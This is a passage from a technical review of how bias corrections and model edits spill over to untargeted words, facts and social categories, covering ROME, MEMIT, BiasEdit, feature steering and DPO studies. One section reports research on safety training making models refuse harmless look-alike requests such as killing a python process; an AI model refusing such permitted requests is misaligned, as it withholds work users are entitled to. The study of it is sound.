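A general fall in raw scores can also lower attributions when the classifier outputs a probability. Suppose a post has a raw score of 1 with the word "transgender" and −1 without it. The corresponding probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the word's attribution is 0.46. If every raw score drops by 2, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.05, and the attribution becomes 0.22. That is a drop of more than half, as with "transgender" in the main experiment, even though the word still adds 2 to the raw score.

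### Controls that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts that different unlisted words will change:

| Cause | Words that should change most | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | Words whose gradients resemble those of the corrected word | Reduce the similarity before the correction |
| Shared word pieces | Words that share a piece with the corrected word, whatever they mean | Compare synonyms that share a piece with synonyms that don't |
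| Same posts | Words that often accompany the corrected word | Remove training posts that contain both, and test on posts without the corrected word |
| General fall in predicting hate | All words, including insults | Correct an unrelated word with equal bias, and compare raw scores |

All four controls need an uncorrected model that starts from the same weights and trains on the same posts in the same order. The effect on "islamic" is the difference between the corrected and uncorrected models on that word, averaged over several training runs. The spelling "moslems" would be a useful test word because it means the same as "muslims", but the two rarely need to appear in the same post. If the effect on "moslems" is as large as the effect on "islamic", appearing in the same posts as "muslims" can't be the main reason for it.

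Two studies of subliminal learning suggest how to check for shared tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small set of added weights that researchers could switch on or off at individual tokens. Switching them on only at tokens shared by the training and test prompts reproduced the effect, while switching them on only at the other tokens removed it. Researchers could test a corrected classifier the same way, by activating its new weights only at the shared tokens. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, an apparent reversal of the effect in two Qwen models vanished once the comparison was limited to numbers of the same length, so test words should have the same number of tokens.

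Reducing the similarity before training is the most direct test of whether it is the cause. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a related problem in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones that look alike, such as "How to kill a python process". They found high gradient similarity between the two kinds of request, so before the safety training they added a stage that pushed the model's internal vectors for them apart. This reduced the gradient similarity.

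With Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of harmless look-alike requests that the model answered from 59% to 85% on a test set held out from the extra stage. The share of safe responses to harmful requests hardly changed (93% before, 91% after). Adding harmless look-alikes directly to the safety training left the share of look-alikes answered at 59%, so the extra examples alone don't explain the improvement.

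The experiment doesn't isolate similarity completely, because the added stage taught the model to tell the two kinds of request apart. Lu and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training made Qwen2.5-1.5B more likely to refuse in general. Even for prompts like a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the probability of refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases. The added stage prevented both this rise and the one for look-alikes. A similar experiment on identity terms would train the model to separate "muslims" from "islamic", correct its bias on "muslims", and then measure changes in both "islamic" and a set of equally biased but unrelated words. If only "islamic" changed less than it did without this separation, similarity would be the likely cause of the original change.

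## 2023 to 2026: edits to facts and stereotypes in language models

Researchers debiased the hate-speech classifiers of 2018 to 2022 while training them to detect hate, which made it hard to tell which changes came from the debiasing. Model editing changes a model that has already been trained, so any difference afterwards comes from the edit. Researchers developed it mainly to update facts, and they have measured its side effects in much more detail than those of earlier bias corrections. They have since also used it to edit stereotypes.

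### Two opposed demands

When the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris to Miami, an edit to a language model should change its answers about which team he plays for and which country he lives in, but not about who his mother is. More generally, an edit should change whatever follows from the new fact and nothing else. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), researchers usually check four properties: whether the edit works at all (reliability), whether it carries over to paraphrases (generalization), whether the model can reason from the new fact (portability), and whether unrelated knowledge stays the same (locality).

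These demands conflict because of how edits work. ROME, one of the best-known methods, treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model processes "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of", the layer receives an internal vector *k*, the key, and multiplies it by its weights *W*. ROME works out which output would make the model answer "Syria" instead of "United States". If that output differs from the present one by *r*, the smallest change to the weights that produces it is Δ = *rk*ᵀ/‖*k*‖². The output for any other key *k*′ then changes by

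$$\Delta k'=\frac{k\cdot k'}{\|k\|^2}\;r$$

If a second key has the same length as the first and a cosine of 0.8 with it, it receives 80% of the change, like the neighbour in the hand-solved classifier. This helps if the second key belongs to a paraphrase of the same question, but is harmful if it belongs to a different fact about DiCaprio. ROME adjusts the formula to limit the effect on keys that are common in ordinary text, but keys close to the first can still change.

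MEMIT spreads a weight change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary gradient into a local edit. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the new fact but limits how much each weight can change.

### Edits that reach the wrong facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. They took facts from the public database Wikidata, edited them in several models, and asked the models about related facts. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows five of their six tests, using the example of adding a sibling for the musician Prince. The alias figure is the lowest for any model and method, and the others are averages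 for ROME on GPT-2.

| What the question tests | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the same person | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | at least 86.8% |
| A logical consequence | The siblings of the new sibling | 26.5% |
| A fact reached through the new sibling | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| A fact reached through Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
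| A fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6% |

The model had answered correctly on all the facts in the last row before the edits, so the edits caused it to get more than 60% of them wrong. The edits therefore changed many other answers, often ones that should have stayed the same. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2. The model kept its old answer in only 27% of them, gave an evasive answer such as "unknown" in 31%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 42%.

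Averaged over all six tests, the methods that change weights scored between 38% and 66%. Writing "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question worked better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Logical consequences were harder to update for famous people and places. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

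Most of these results concern related facts, but the alias test comes closest to the question of related words, since "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" refer to the same person, much as "muslims" and "moslems" refer to the same people. An edit to one name nearly always carried over to the other. However, both names contain "Prince", so shared tokens may partly explain why the edits carried over.

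### Which related facts change

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, used the same test set to look for a way of predicting ripple effects. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts:

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here *qₓ* and *aₓ* are the question and original answer for the edited fact, *qᵧ* and *aᵧ* are those for the related fact, and θ is the model's weights. This measure is the gradient similarity from the first-order formula divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths.

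Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how often the model gave the correct new answer to the related question and how much more probable that answer had become. Both measures rose with GradSim, with correlations as high as 0.85. The formula did not guarantee this result, because ROME and MEMIT do not take ordinary gradient steps. However, the data points formed two separate clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either one.

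They also examined three kinds of failure:

- After an edit that made DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between a statement and its negation was very high.
- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model could answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". GradSim was much higher for the wrong answer than for the right one.
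- In Baichuan, a bilingual model, an edit in English or Chinese rarely carried over to the other language. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

Qin and colleagues summarise these failures as cases of low GradSim, but this fits only the bilingual case well. In the negation case, GradSim was high and the edit changed answers it should not have. A high value therefore indicates that an answer is likely to change, but not whether it should. Correcting a stereotype about Muslims might similarly change how the model treats a denial of that stereotype.

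For facts that an edit should have left unchanged, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects. The result also means that an engineer could not rely on GradSim to find the facts or words that an edit would harm.

A later measure compares the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that this measure's rank correlation with observed ripple effects was on average 62.2% higher than that of gradient-based measures, and that it was 2.74 times as fast to compute. Similarity between internal representations may therefore predict ripple effects better than the theory of small gradient steps suggests. The result does not extend to the input embeddings that Cai and colleagues compared in 2022. As with GradSim, the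 evidence is only a correlation with ripple effects and does not establish a cause.

### Measuring the coupling between neighbours

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues measured both the wanted and unwanted changes caused by edits to GPT-J. For each edit, they assembled one set of related facts that should change and another that should not. Across five editing methods, the edits correctly changed an average of 62.5% of the first set and wrongly changed 64.7% of the second.

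AlphaEdit limits its changes to directions that leave a stored sample of existing knowledge untouched, yet it broke the largest share of neighbouring facts (71.2%). Protecting a general sample evidently does not protect the facts closest to the edit. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had both the highest share of correct changes (68.2%) and the lowest share of broken facts (54.5%), so a method can spread edits better without breaking more facts.

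Huang and colleagues then measured three features of each neighbourhood before the edit, and divided the edits into thirds by each one:

| Feature | How they measured it | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the edit | Cosine between the keys | Most correct changes at medium closeness | More damage when closer |
| Links from pretraining | Cosine between the gradients | More correct changes, for most methods | Weaker relationship |
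| Density | How tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved cluster | No comparable gain | More damage when denser |

The formula for ROME predicts the damage to close neighbours. The drop in correct changes at high closeness may occur because one small change to the weights can't easily send two nearly identical keys to different outputs, such as "Syria" for citizenship and "Arabic" for language. Huang and colleagues later designed a method that plans the edit and the changes to its neighbours together.

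These correlations come from a single 2021 model and concern neighbouring facts. If words behave the same way, the words most at risk are those that have representations very close to the corrected word's but need different treatment, such as slurs for the same group.

### Editing one person changes the answers about others

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, tested whether the damage is worse for some social groups. They assembled 3,516 edits to facts about people's gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace and native language. One edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. The researchers then asked the edited models about other people for whom the new answer was already correct, such as Barack Obama, whose native language is English.

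For each of these people, they subtracted the probability of the replaced answer ("Dutch") from that of the true one ("English"), and compared the difference before and after the edit:

$$D_d=\big[P(\text{true})-P(\text{replaced})\big]_{\text{after}}-\big[P(\text{true})-P(\text{replaced})\big]_{\text{before}}$$

A negative value means the model became less confident in a correct answer about a person the edit did not target. The table gives the averages for GPT-J after edits to citizenship.

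| People asked about | Constrained fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | −0.03 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Black | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| White | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| From East Asia | −0.09 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| From Africa | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| From North America | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The large falls occurred with MEND. They were statistically significant and much larger for people from East Asia and Africa than for people from North America. MEMIT mostly made GPT-J more confident in the citizenship of the same groups. (Another table in the paper gives most of MEMIT's figures by region with the opposite sign, but both tables by race give positive figures for Black and East Asian people.) The formula for ROME implies that an edit that makes one person Chinese should make "China" more probable for people with similar representations. MEMIT, which extends ROME, fits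 that expectation and MEND does not, so the direction of a side effect depends on the editing method.

Halevy and colleagues concluded that the model had probably entangled citizenship with race. Their breakdown suggests that country or region is a better explanation, because citizens of North American countries were less affected whatever their race. The evidence is also limited, because 77 of the 90 citizenship options were in Europe, six in Asia and two in Africa. The African result may therefore reflect the treatment of only two countries.

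They also applied MEMIT to two versions each of Llama 2 and Mistral. Many of the falls in confidence were significant, but the largest average fall for any racial or regional group was only about 0.03. For these models, counting how often confidence fell makes the effect look worse than measuring how far it fell.

Edits had larger effects on other facts about the same person. Before any edit, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of the people in one test. Editing their gender lowered this to 17% with constrained fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. Edits to birthplace or citizenship also tended to make answers about field of work less accurate, but answers about gender hardly changed after edits to other facts.

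Three annotators then compared 252 pairs of longer texts that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. One edited model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". The annotators scored each pair 1 if a flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before and 0 if there was no difference. The average score was 0.51 for sexism after edits to gender and 0.17 for xenophobia after edits to citizenship.

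These scores reflect both damage from the edit and bias the model already had. Most of the gender edits changed a man's gender to female, and most of the citizenship edits replaced a European country with one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. GPT-J may write sexist text about real women without any edit. Comparing its descriptions of real women with its descriptions of the men edited to be female would have separated the two causes.

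### Editing stereotypes directly

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing*, used editing to reduce bias, which in *Flex Tape* had been a side effect of changing facts. From StereoSet, a standard collection of sentences in stereotyped and less stereotyped versions, they kept only the pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability. Llama 2 7B, for instance, gave "Arab people are rich" a higher probability than "Arab people are poor". Each edit was meant to make the less stereotyped version the more probable one.

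Single edits succeeded in 95.8% of cases with ROME, 94.2% with MEMIT and 91.7% with MEND, and they hardly changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts. With ROME, the edited sentence was also more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one in 94.6% of cases. But paraphrases of the edited sentence were more probable than paraphrases of the stereotyped one in only 5.0% of cases, so the edits had mostly raised the probability of one particular wording.

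The second test is very strict. Yan and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each sentence with GPT-3.5, and an edit passed only if every paraphrase on one side beat every paraphrase on the other in all nine comparisons. Edits could therefore have partly spread to many paraphrases and still produced a figure of 5%. Even so, that is far below the success rate of factual edits on aliases. One likely reason is that a factual edit typically changes one or two tokens, whereas these edits had to raise the probability of about ten.

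Repeated edits caused more serious problems. After hundreds of edits in a row, the success rate on the sentences already edited fell to about 40% for most methods. With ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, 89% of unrelated answers stayed the same after one edit, 30% after 16 and 1% after all 929. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar damage from factual editing, where a model's performance on other tasks approached random guessing after a few edits.

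SERAC was the exception, with a success rate of nearly 100%. It stores the edits in a memory and leaves the original weights unchanged. A classifier checks whether a stored edit applies to a new sentence, and if so, a separate model handles that sentence. But SERAC also reduced the system's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Did the correction spread to other stereotypes?

Yan and colleagues also edited one type of stereotype and tested the others. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which Llama 2 preferred the less stereotyped sentence after ROME edits. Every figure was zero before the edits because the researchers had kept only pairs for which the model preferred the more stereotyped sentence.

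| Type edited | Number of edits | Race | Gender | Religion | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 393 | 45.8 | 33.6 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| Gender | 113 | 36.9 | 42.5 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Religion | 44 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 36.4 | 38.5 |
| Profession | 379 | 37.9 | 32.7 | 20.5 | 44.1 |

They interpret success rates of about 30% on other types as generalization, but damage to the model could also explain them, since a model that had lost its preferences and chose at random would score 50% in every column. After all the edits, ROME had reduced Llama 2's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, from 69.1% to 50.1%, about what guessing would achieve. The model's score on CrowS-Pairs, another test of stereotypes, fell from 66.9% to 47.5%. A model with no preference would also score 50% on that test, so the apparent reduction in bias may largely be damage.

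Two results support this reading. Editing 44 religious stereotypes changed a larger share of the model's preferences about professions (38.5%) than about religion (36.4%). SERAC, which can't spread a correction through the main model's weights, scored between 20% and 34% on types of stereotype it had not edited. Those changes must come from sentences that its classifier passed to the other model.

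The effect was partly specific to the type of stereotype edited. In every column of the table, the type that ROME had edited scored highest, by 6 to 9 points over the next best. But the table compares broad types of stereotype, so it provides no direct evidence about words of similar meaning.

### BiasEdit and its synonym test

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, tested similar words more directly. Their method trains small editor networks that read a batch of sentences and calculate a change to a few of the model's layers. Each StereoSet sentence has a blank, as in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with a stereotyped option ("soft"), an anti-stereotyped one ("determined") and a meaningless one ("fish"). The editors learn from two losses:

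$$L_d=\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_a)+\mathrm{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_s)\qquad\qquad L_r=\mathrm{KL}(P_m^{\text{before}}\,\|\,P_m^{\text{after}})$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Pₛ*, *Pₐ* and *Pₘ* are the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions, and a *Pₘ* marked as pre-edit comes from the model before editing. The debiasing loss *L_d* brings *Pₛ* and *Pₐ* closer together, while the retention loss *L_r* discourages changes to *Pₘ*. Training minimises *L_d* + λ*L_r*, where λ sets the weight of the retention loss. Without that loss, the editors badly damaged the models' ability to tell sense from nonsense.

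The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which the model prefers the stereotyped option, so 50 is neutral. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one. For the synonym test, Xu and colleagues replaced words such as "soft" and "determined" with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. The editors had not been trained on these words.

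| Model and category | Stereotype score before | after | Change in language modelling score | Synonyms: stereotype score before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, gender | 65.58 | 49.42 | −8.82 | 52.53 | 52.53 |
| GPT-2 medium, race | 61.63 | 56.34 | −5.12 | 53.71 | 48.53 |
| GPT-2 medium, religion | 62.57 | 53.55 | −1.92 | 64.30 | 55.82 |
| Gemma 2B, gender | 69.25 | 48.59 | −4.78 | 51.79 | 51.84 |
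| Gemma 2B, race | 64.21 | 55.86 | −4.35 | 54.39 | 50.29 |
| Gemma 2B, religion | 62.39 | 47.36 | −5.44 | 58.89 | 54.76 |
| Mistral 7B, gender | 70.19 | 46.24 | −8.81 | 48.20 | 58.17 |
| Mistral 7B, race | 64.97 | 51.46 | −8.59 | 52.92 | 49.46 |
| Mistral 7B, religion | 56.09 | 50.42 | −0.03 | 53.54 | 58.17 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender | 72.25 | 49.18 | −13.42 | 45.37 | 49.19 |
| Llama 3 8B, race | 65.01 | 53.51 | −11.77 | 58.79 | 53.51 |
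| Llama 3 8B, religion | 60.87 | 51.13 | −10.02 | 58.17 | 51.14 |

BiasEdit brought all 12 scores closer to 50 on the original words. Xu and colleagues describe the drop in language modelling scores as small, but for Llama 3 it was 10 to 13 points. Every edited model still preferred the meaningful option more than 80% of the time, so random choice can't explain most of the improvement.

The score on the synonyms moved closer to 50 in eight of the 12 cases, stayed the same in one and moved away in three. The scores for race improved in all four models. Mistral became clearly more stereotyped on gender and religion, although its scores on the original words had improved.

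Even the eight improvements are weak evidence that the correction spread. For gender, the average score before editing was 69.3 with the original words and 49.5 with the synonyms, so the substitution had already removed the measurable stereotype and left nothing for the edit to correct. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so many of them probably did not fit the sentence. Llama 3's three scores after editing are also almost identical to its scores on the original words, which is unlikely by chance and may be a copying error. Without Llama 3, five of the remaining nine cases improved.

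The test also replaces a trait that a stereotype attaches to girls, "soft", whereas the words in the hate-speech experiment, "muslims" and "islamic", identify a group or its religion. Xu and colleagues swapped identity terms such as "girls" and "boys" in another test and report that the edits removed the bias there too, but "boys" is the opposite of "girls" in this context, not a near-synonym. The editors were trained on gender, race and religion together, so these results don't show whether correcting one category affects another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) later examined that question.

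A related experiment suggests that training a model on a fixed list of associations may change its other associations only a little. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of BERT on Wikipedia sentences in which they had swapped gendered words. One version learned stereotyped pairings from a fixed list, such as women with childcare, and the other learned the reverse. On a WEAT test that used many of the listed words, the two versions scored 0.93 and −0.75, so the association reversed. On the gender sentences in StereoSet, which cover many other associations, they scored 61.0 and 58.9, and both still favoured the stereotype. The gap on CrowS-Pairs was larger, at 57.9 against 52.8. WEAT compares vectors, while the other two tests compare the probabilities of words or sentences, so some of the difference between the results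 may come from the type of test rather than from which words were listed.

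## 2024 to 2026: debiasing one social category changes others

Debiasing can target a whole category of stereotypes, such as those about gender, instead of a single word. Researchers call it spillover when this also changes the model's bias in another category, such as religion, for better or worse. When Yan and colleagues edited one type of stereotype, the model's preferences on other types also shifted, but damage to the model could explain much of that shift. Later studies set out to measure spillover directly.

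### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

The AI company Anthropic found an early case while testing a new way to control its models. Its researchers had identified millions of features, which are directions in the internal vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) that respond to recognisable topics. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the internal vectors while the model processes text. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the effects of steering with 29 features, most related to social bias or politics.

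The researchers measured social bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about nine categories, including gender, age and religion. One feature responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. By contrast, two features related to neutrality and balance tended to reduce bias in all nine categories.

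The evidence for any single effect is limited. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, which made the scores noisy. They also tested 29 features on nine categories, which gave them 261 chances to find a large effect.

The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports that ordinary prompts also had off-target effects. The model chose anti-immigration answers 51.45% of the time when prompted to hold generally anti-abortion views, compared with 16.3% when prompted to support abortion rights in general. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, so the model may have learned that the opinions go together, and this kind of spillover need not be a sign of damage.

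### Four techniques on ten models

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara tested spillover on a much larger scale. They applied four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights, targeting gender, profession, race and religion in turn. Two techniques apply the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to a model's internal vectors: logit steering removes the bias direction in one layer, and activation patching removes it in the last five. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes and examples of neutral statements. The fourth, BiasEdit, used editors trained on one category at a time.

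This made 160 interventions. The researchers tested each one on all four categories, which gave 160 on-target and 480 off-target results. They used the StereoSet items whose options are whole sentences instead of single words. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotyped option is "He doesn't speak English" and the anti-stereotyped one is "He went to college and is a teacher".

Their overall measure, the ICAT score, combines StereoSet's language modelling score (LMS) with its stereotype score (SS), for which 50 is neutral:

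$$\mathrm{ICAT}=\mathrm{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\,100-\mathrm{SS})}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100, and a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0. Because ICAT combines coherence (LMS) with bias (SS), it can fall even when bias falls. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If debiasing lowers its SS to 54 but also lowers its LMS to 75, the model prefers stereotypes less often, but its ICAT drops to 69.

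The interventions significantly improved the on-target ICAT in 20.6% of cases (33 of 160) and significantly worsened the off-target ICAT in 31.5% (about 151 of 480). These figures don't show whether debiasing does more harm off target than on target, because that would require comparing the 31.5% with the share of on-target scores that significantly worsened.

On average, interventions aimed at race lowered the ICAT score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20 (t(39) = −2.28, p < 0.05). But interventions aimed at profession lowered the profession score by almost the same amount, 3.16 points. This looks more like general damage that shows up in the profession test than a specific link between race and profession. The statistical evidence is also modest. With 16 pairs of target and test category, about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the 40 runs behind each average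 come from only ten models.

Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score of the targeted category in 72.5% of its runs, prompt debiasing in 45.0%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35.0%. An arbitrary change to a model might do so about half the time. Side effects in the failed runs therefore weren't part of a trade-off, though some other runs did reduce stereotypes in the targeted category while increasing them in others.

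Religion was the most volatile category, with both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations when debiasing targeted other categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that models entangle religion with the other categories because text about religion often also concerns ethnicity, gender roles and jobs. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that the religion test is small. It has only 78 items, compared with 242 for gender, 827 for profession and 976 for race, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points for religion and by 0.1 for race. Gender has the second-smallest test and was the second most volatile category, as you would expect if test size explained the volatility.

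Overall scores can also hide which answers changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The overall scores did not show this difference.

### Training on gender questions alone

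Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on BBQ questions about gender and tested them on all the other categories.

Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. In one of them, two parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a bad teacher. The text doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The clear version adds that the female teacher has had many negative reviews, so she is the right answer. A model has to use such evidence even if it fits a stereotype.

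The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which shows the model a question *x* with a right answer *y*ᵣ and a wrong answer *y*ᵥ, and minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_v\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_v\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the current model's probability for an answer, π₀ is the original model's, and β was 0.1. The loss falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one, compared with the original model. Each of the 3,847 training questions has two wrong answers, so it gave two training pairs. The researchers kept questions about transgender people out of the training set and treated them as a separate category.

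Accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions combined rose significantly in every category for every model. The average gains were 14.52 points for Mistral, 7.56 for Llama and 3.69 for Qwen. These averages include gender, even the questions used in training. Across the other nine categories, the average gains work out to 13.0, 5.9 and 3.6 points.

Separating the two kinds of question gives a different picture. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the categories:

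| Category | Mistral: ambiguous | clear | Llama: ambiguous | clear | Qwen: ambiguous | clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | +10.77 | +29.57 | +19.80 | +10.60 | +0.62 | +8.11 |
| Race | +6.55 | +25.48 | +11.55 | +3.49 | +1.48 | +1.31 |
| Religion | +0.93 | +23.46 | +2.42 | +17.16 | +2.83 | +7.34 |
| Disability | +2.20 | +26.74 | −3.98 | +9.13 | +4.24 | +4.89 |
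| Physical appearance | −11.02 | +25.13 | −14.34 | +20.25 | −2.41 | +8.75 |

All three models became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance (p < 0.001 for each). Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (by 5.63 points, p = 0.003) and disability (p = 0.011). In categories other than gender, the average gain on ambiguous questions was only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.3 for Llama. Qwen's average is uncertain because its figures for ambiguous questions about transgender people and sexual orientation don't match the accuracies the paper gives for ambiguous and unambiguous questions combined.

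Paraschou and colleagues note that Mistral often failed to answer in the required format before training, and that its rate of valid answers rose by 4% to 11% in the other categories afterward. The published accuracies appear to cover only valid answers, so the accuracies before and after training are based on different sets of questions. This difference can't explain Mistral's 11-point drop on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. The model gave valid answers to 30 more of those questions after training, and getting all 30 wrong would have lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points. Llama and Qwen answered all of these questions in the required format both before and after training.

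A bigger problem is that the models were trained and tested on the same benchmark, BBQ, so they could learn how its questions work without becoming less biased. The large gains on clear questions in every category suggest that they did. Training a comparison model on BBQ-style questions about something neutral, such as which of two cars broke down, would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

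The losses may have a similar cause. The right answer is always a person on clear questions and some version of "unknown" on ambiguous ones. If training made the models more likely to name someone, accuracy would rise on clear questions and fall on ambiguous ones, as it did for physical appearance, which had the largest gain on clear questions of any category in Llama and Qwen. Naming a person without evidence is an error, but it only reflects a stereotype if the model tends to pick the person the stereotype suggests. Accuracy doesn't measure that tendency, but BBQ's bias score, which Anthropic used, does.

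### Reports of helpful spillover

Several other studies from 2026 report that debiasing one category also reduced bias in others. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes a method that debiased BERT and two related models for gender and race only. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also improved for socioeconomic status, nationality, religion and physical appearance. The paper suggests the biases are "probably" correlated inside the models. A neutral score is 50, and the correction overshot it in the smallest model, TinyBERT, whose overall score fell from 58.16 to 46.22.

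*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) finds neurons that carry knowledge about bias and strengthens them, rather than trying to remove bias. Strengthening neurons found with just three yes/no questions about race and problem-solving also reduced other stereotypes.

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. One of them has the model recognise a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong and replace it with a neutral interpretation. In the best result, bias on categories left out of the training fell by 14.8 percentage points, but across the study training alone helped only modestly. Most of the improvement came from having the model revise its own answers. The procedure is the same whichever group a question concerns, so it isn't surprising that it works for groups the training left out.

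Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, tried to isolate what different biases have in common. They worked with two models that handle both text and images. In a model without stereotypes, they reasoned, changing "male CEO" to "female CEO" should shift the internal vectors in the same way as changing "male nurse" to "female nurse". For each occupation *c*, they therefore took the shift Δ(*c*) and subtracted the average shift over all occupations:

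$$\delta(c)=\Delta(c)-\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$$

Lin and colleagues intended the average shift to represent legitimate knowledge about gender, and treated what remained as bias. The shifts for individual occupations differed from the average by an angle of about 30°. The researchers repeated this for race and age, extracted the main directions that the three biases shared, and removed those directions from the model. This also reduced bias about socioeconomic status, which they had not used to find the directions.

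All four papers introduce the methods they test, whereas Chand and colleagues and Paraschou and colleagues examined existing ones, which may partly explain why the results look so different. Another possible reason is that three of the four methods, like Anthropic's neutrality features, act on something that isn't specific to one category, such as knowledge about bias or a general procedure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method in *A Heuristic Perspective* is an exception.

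### When a model reads "black" as a colour

Developers also debias models across several categories at once through alignment, the training that usually follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested how alignment affects racial bias by comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked the model how much it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself.

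| Measure | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: biased associations accepted | 49.6% | 8.13% | 0% |
| Implicit: "black" paired with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

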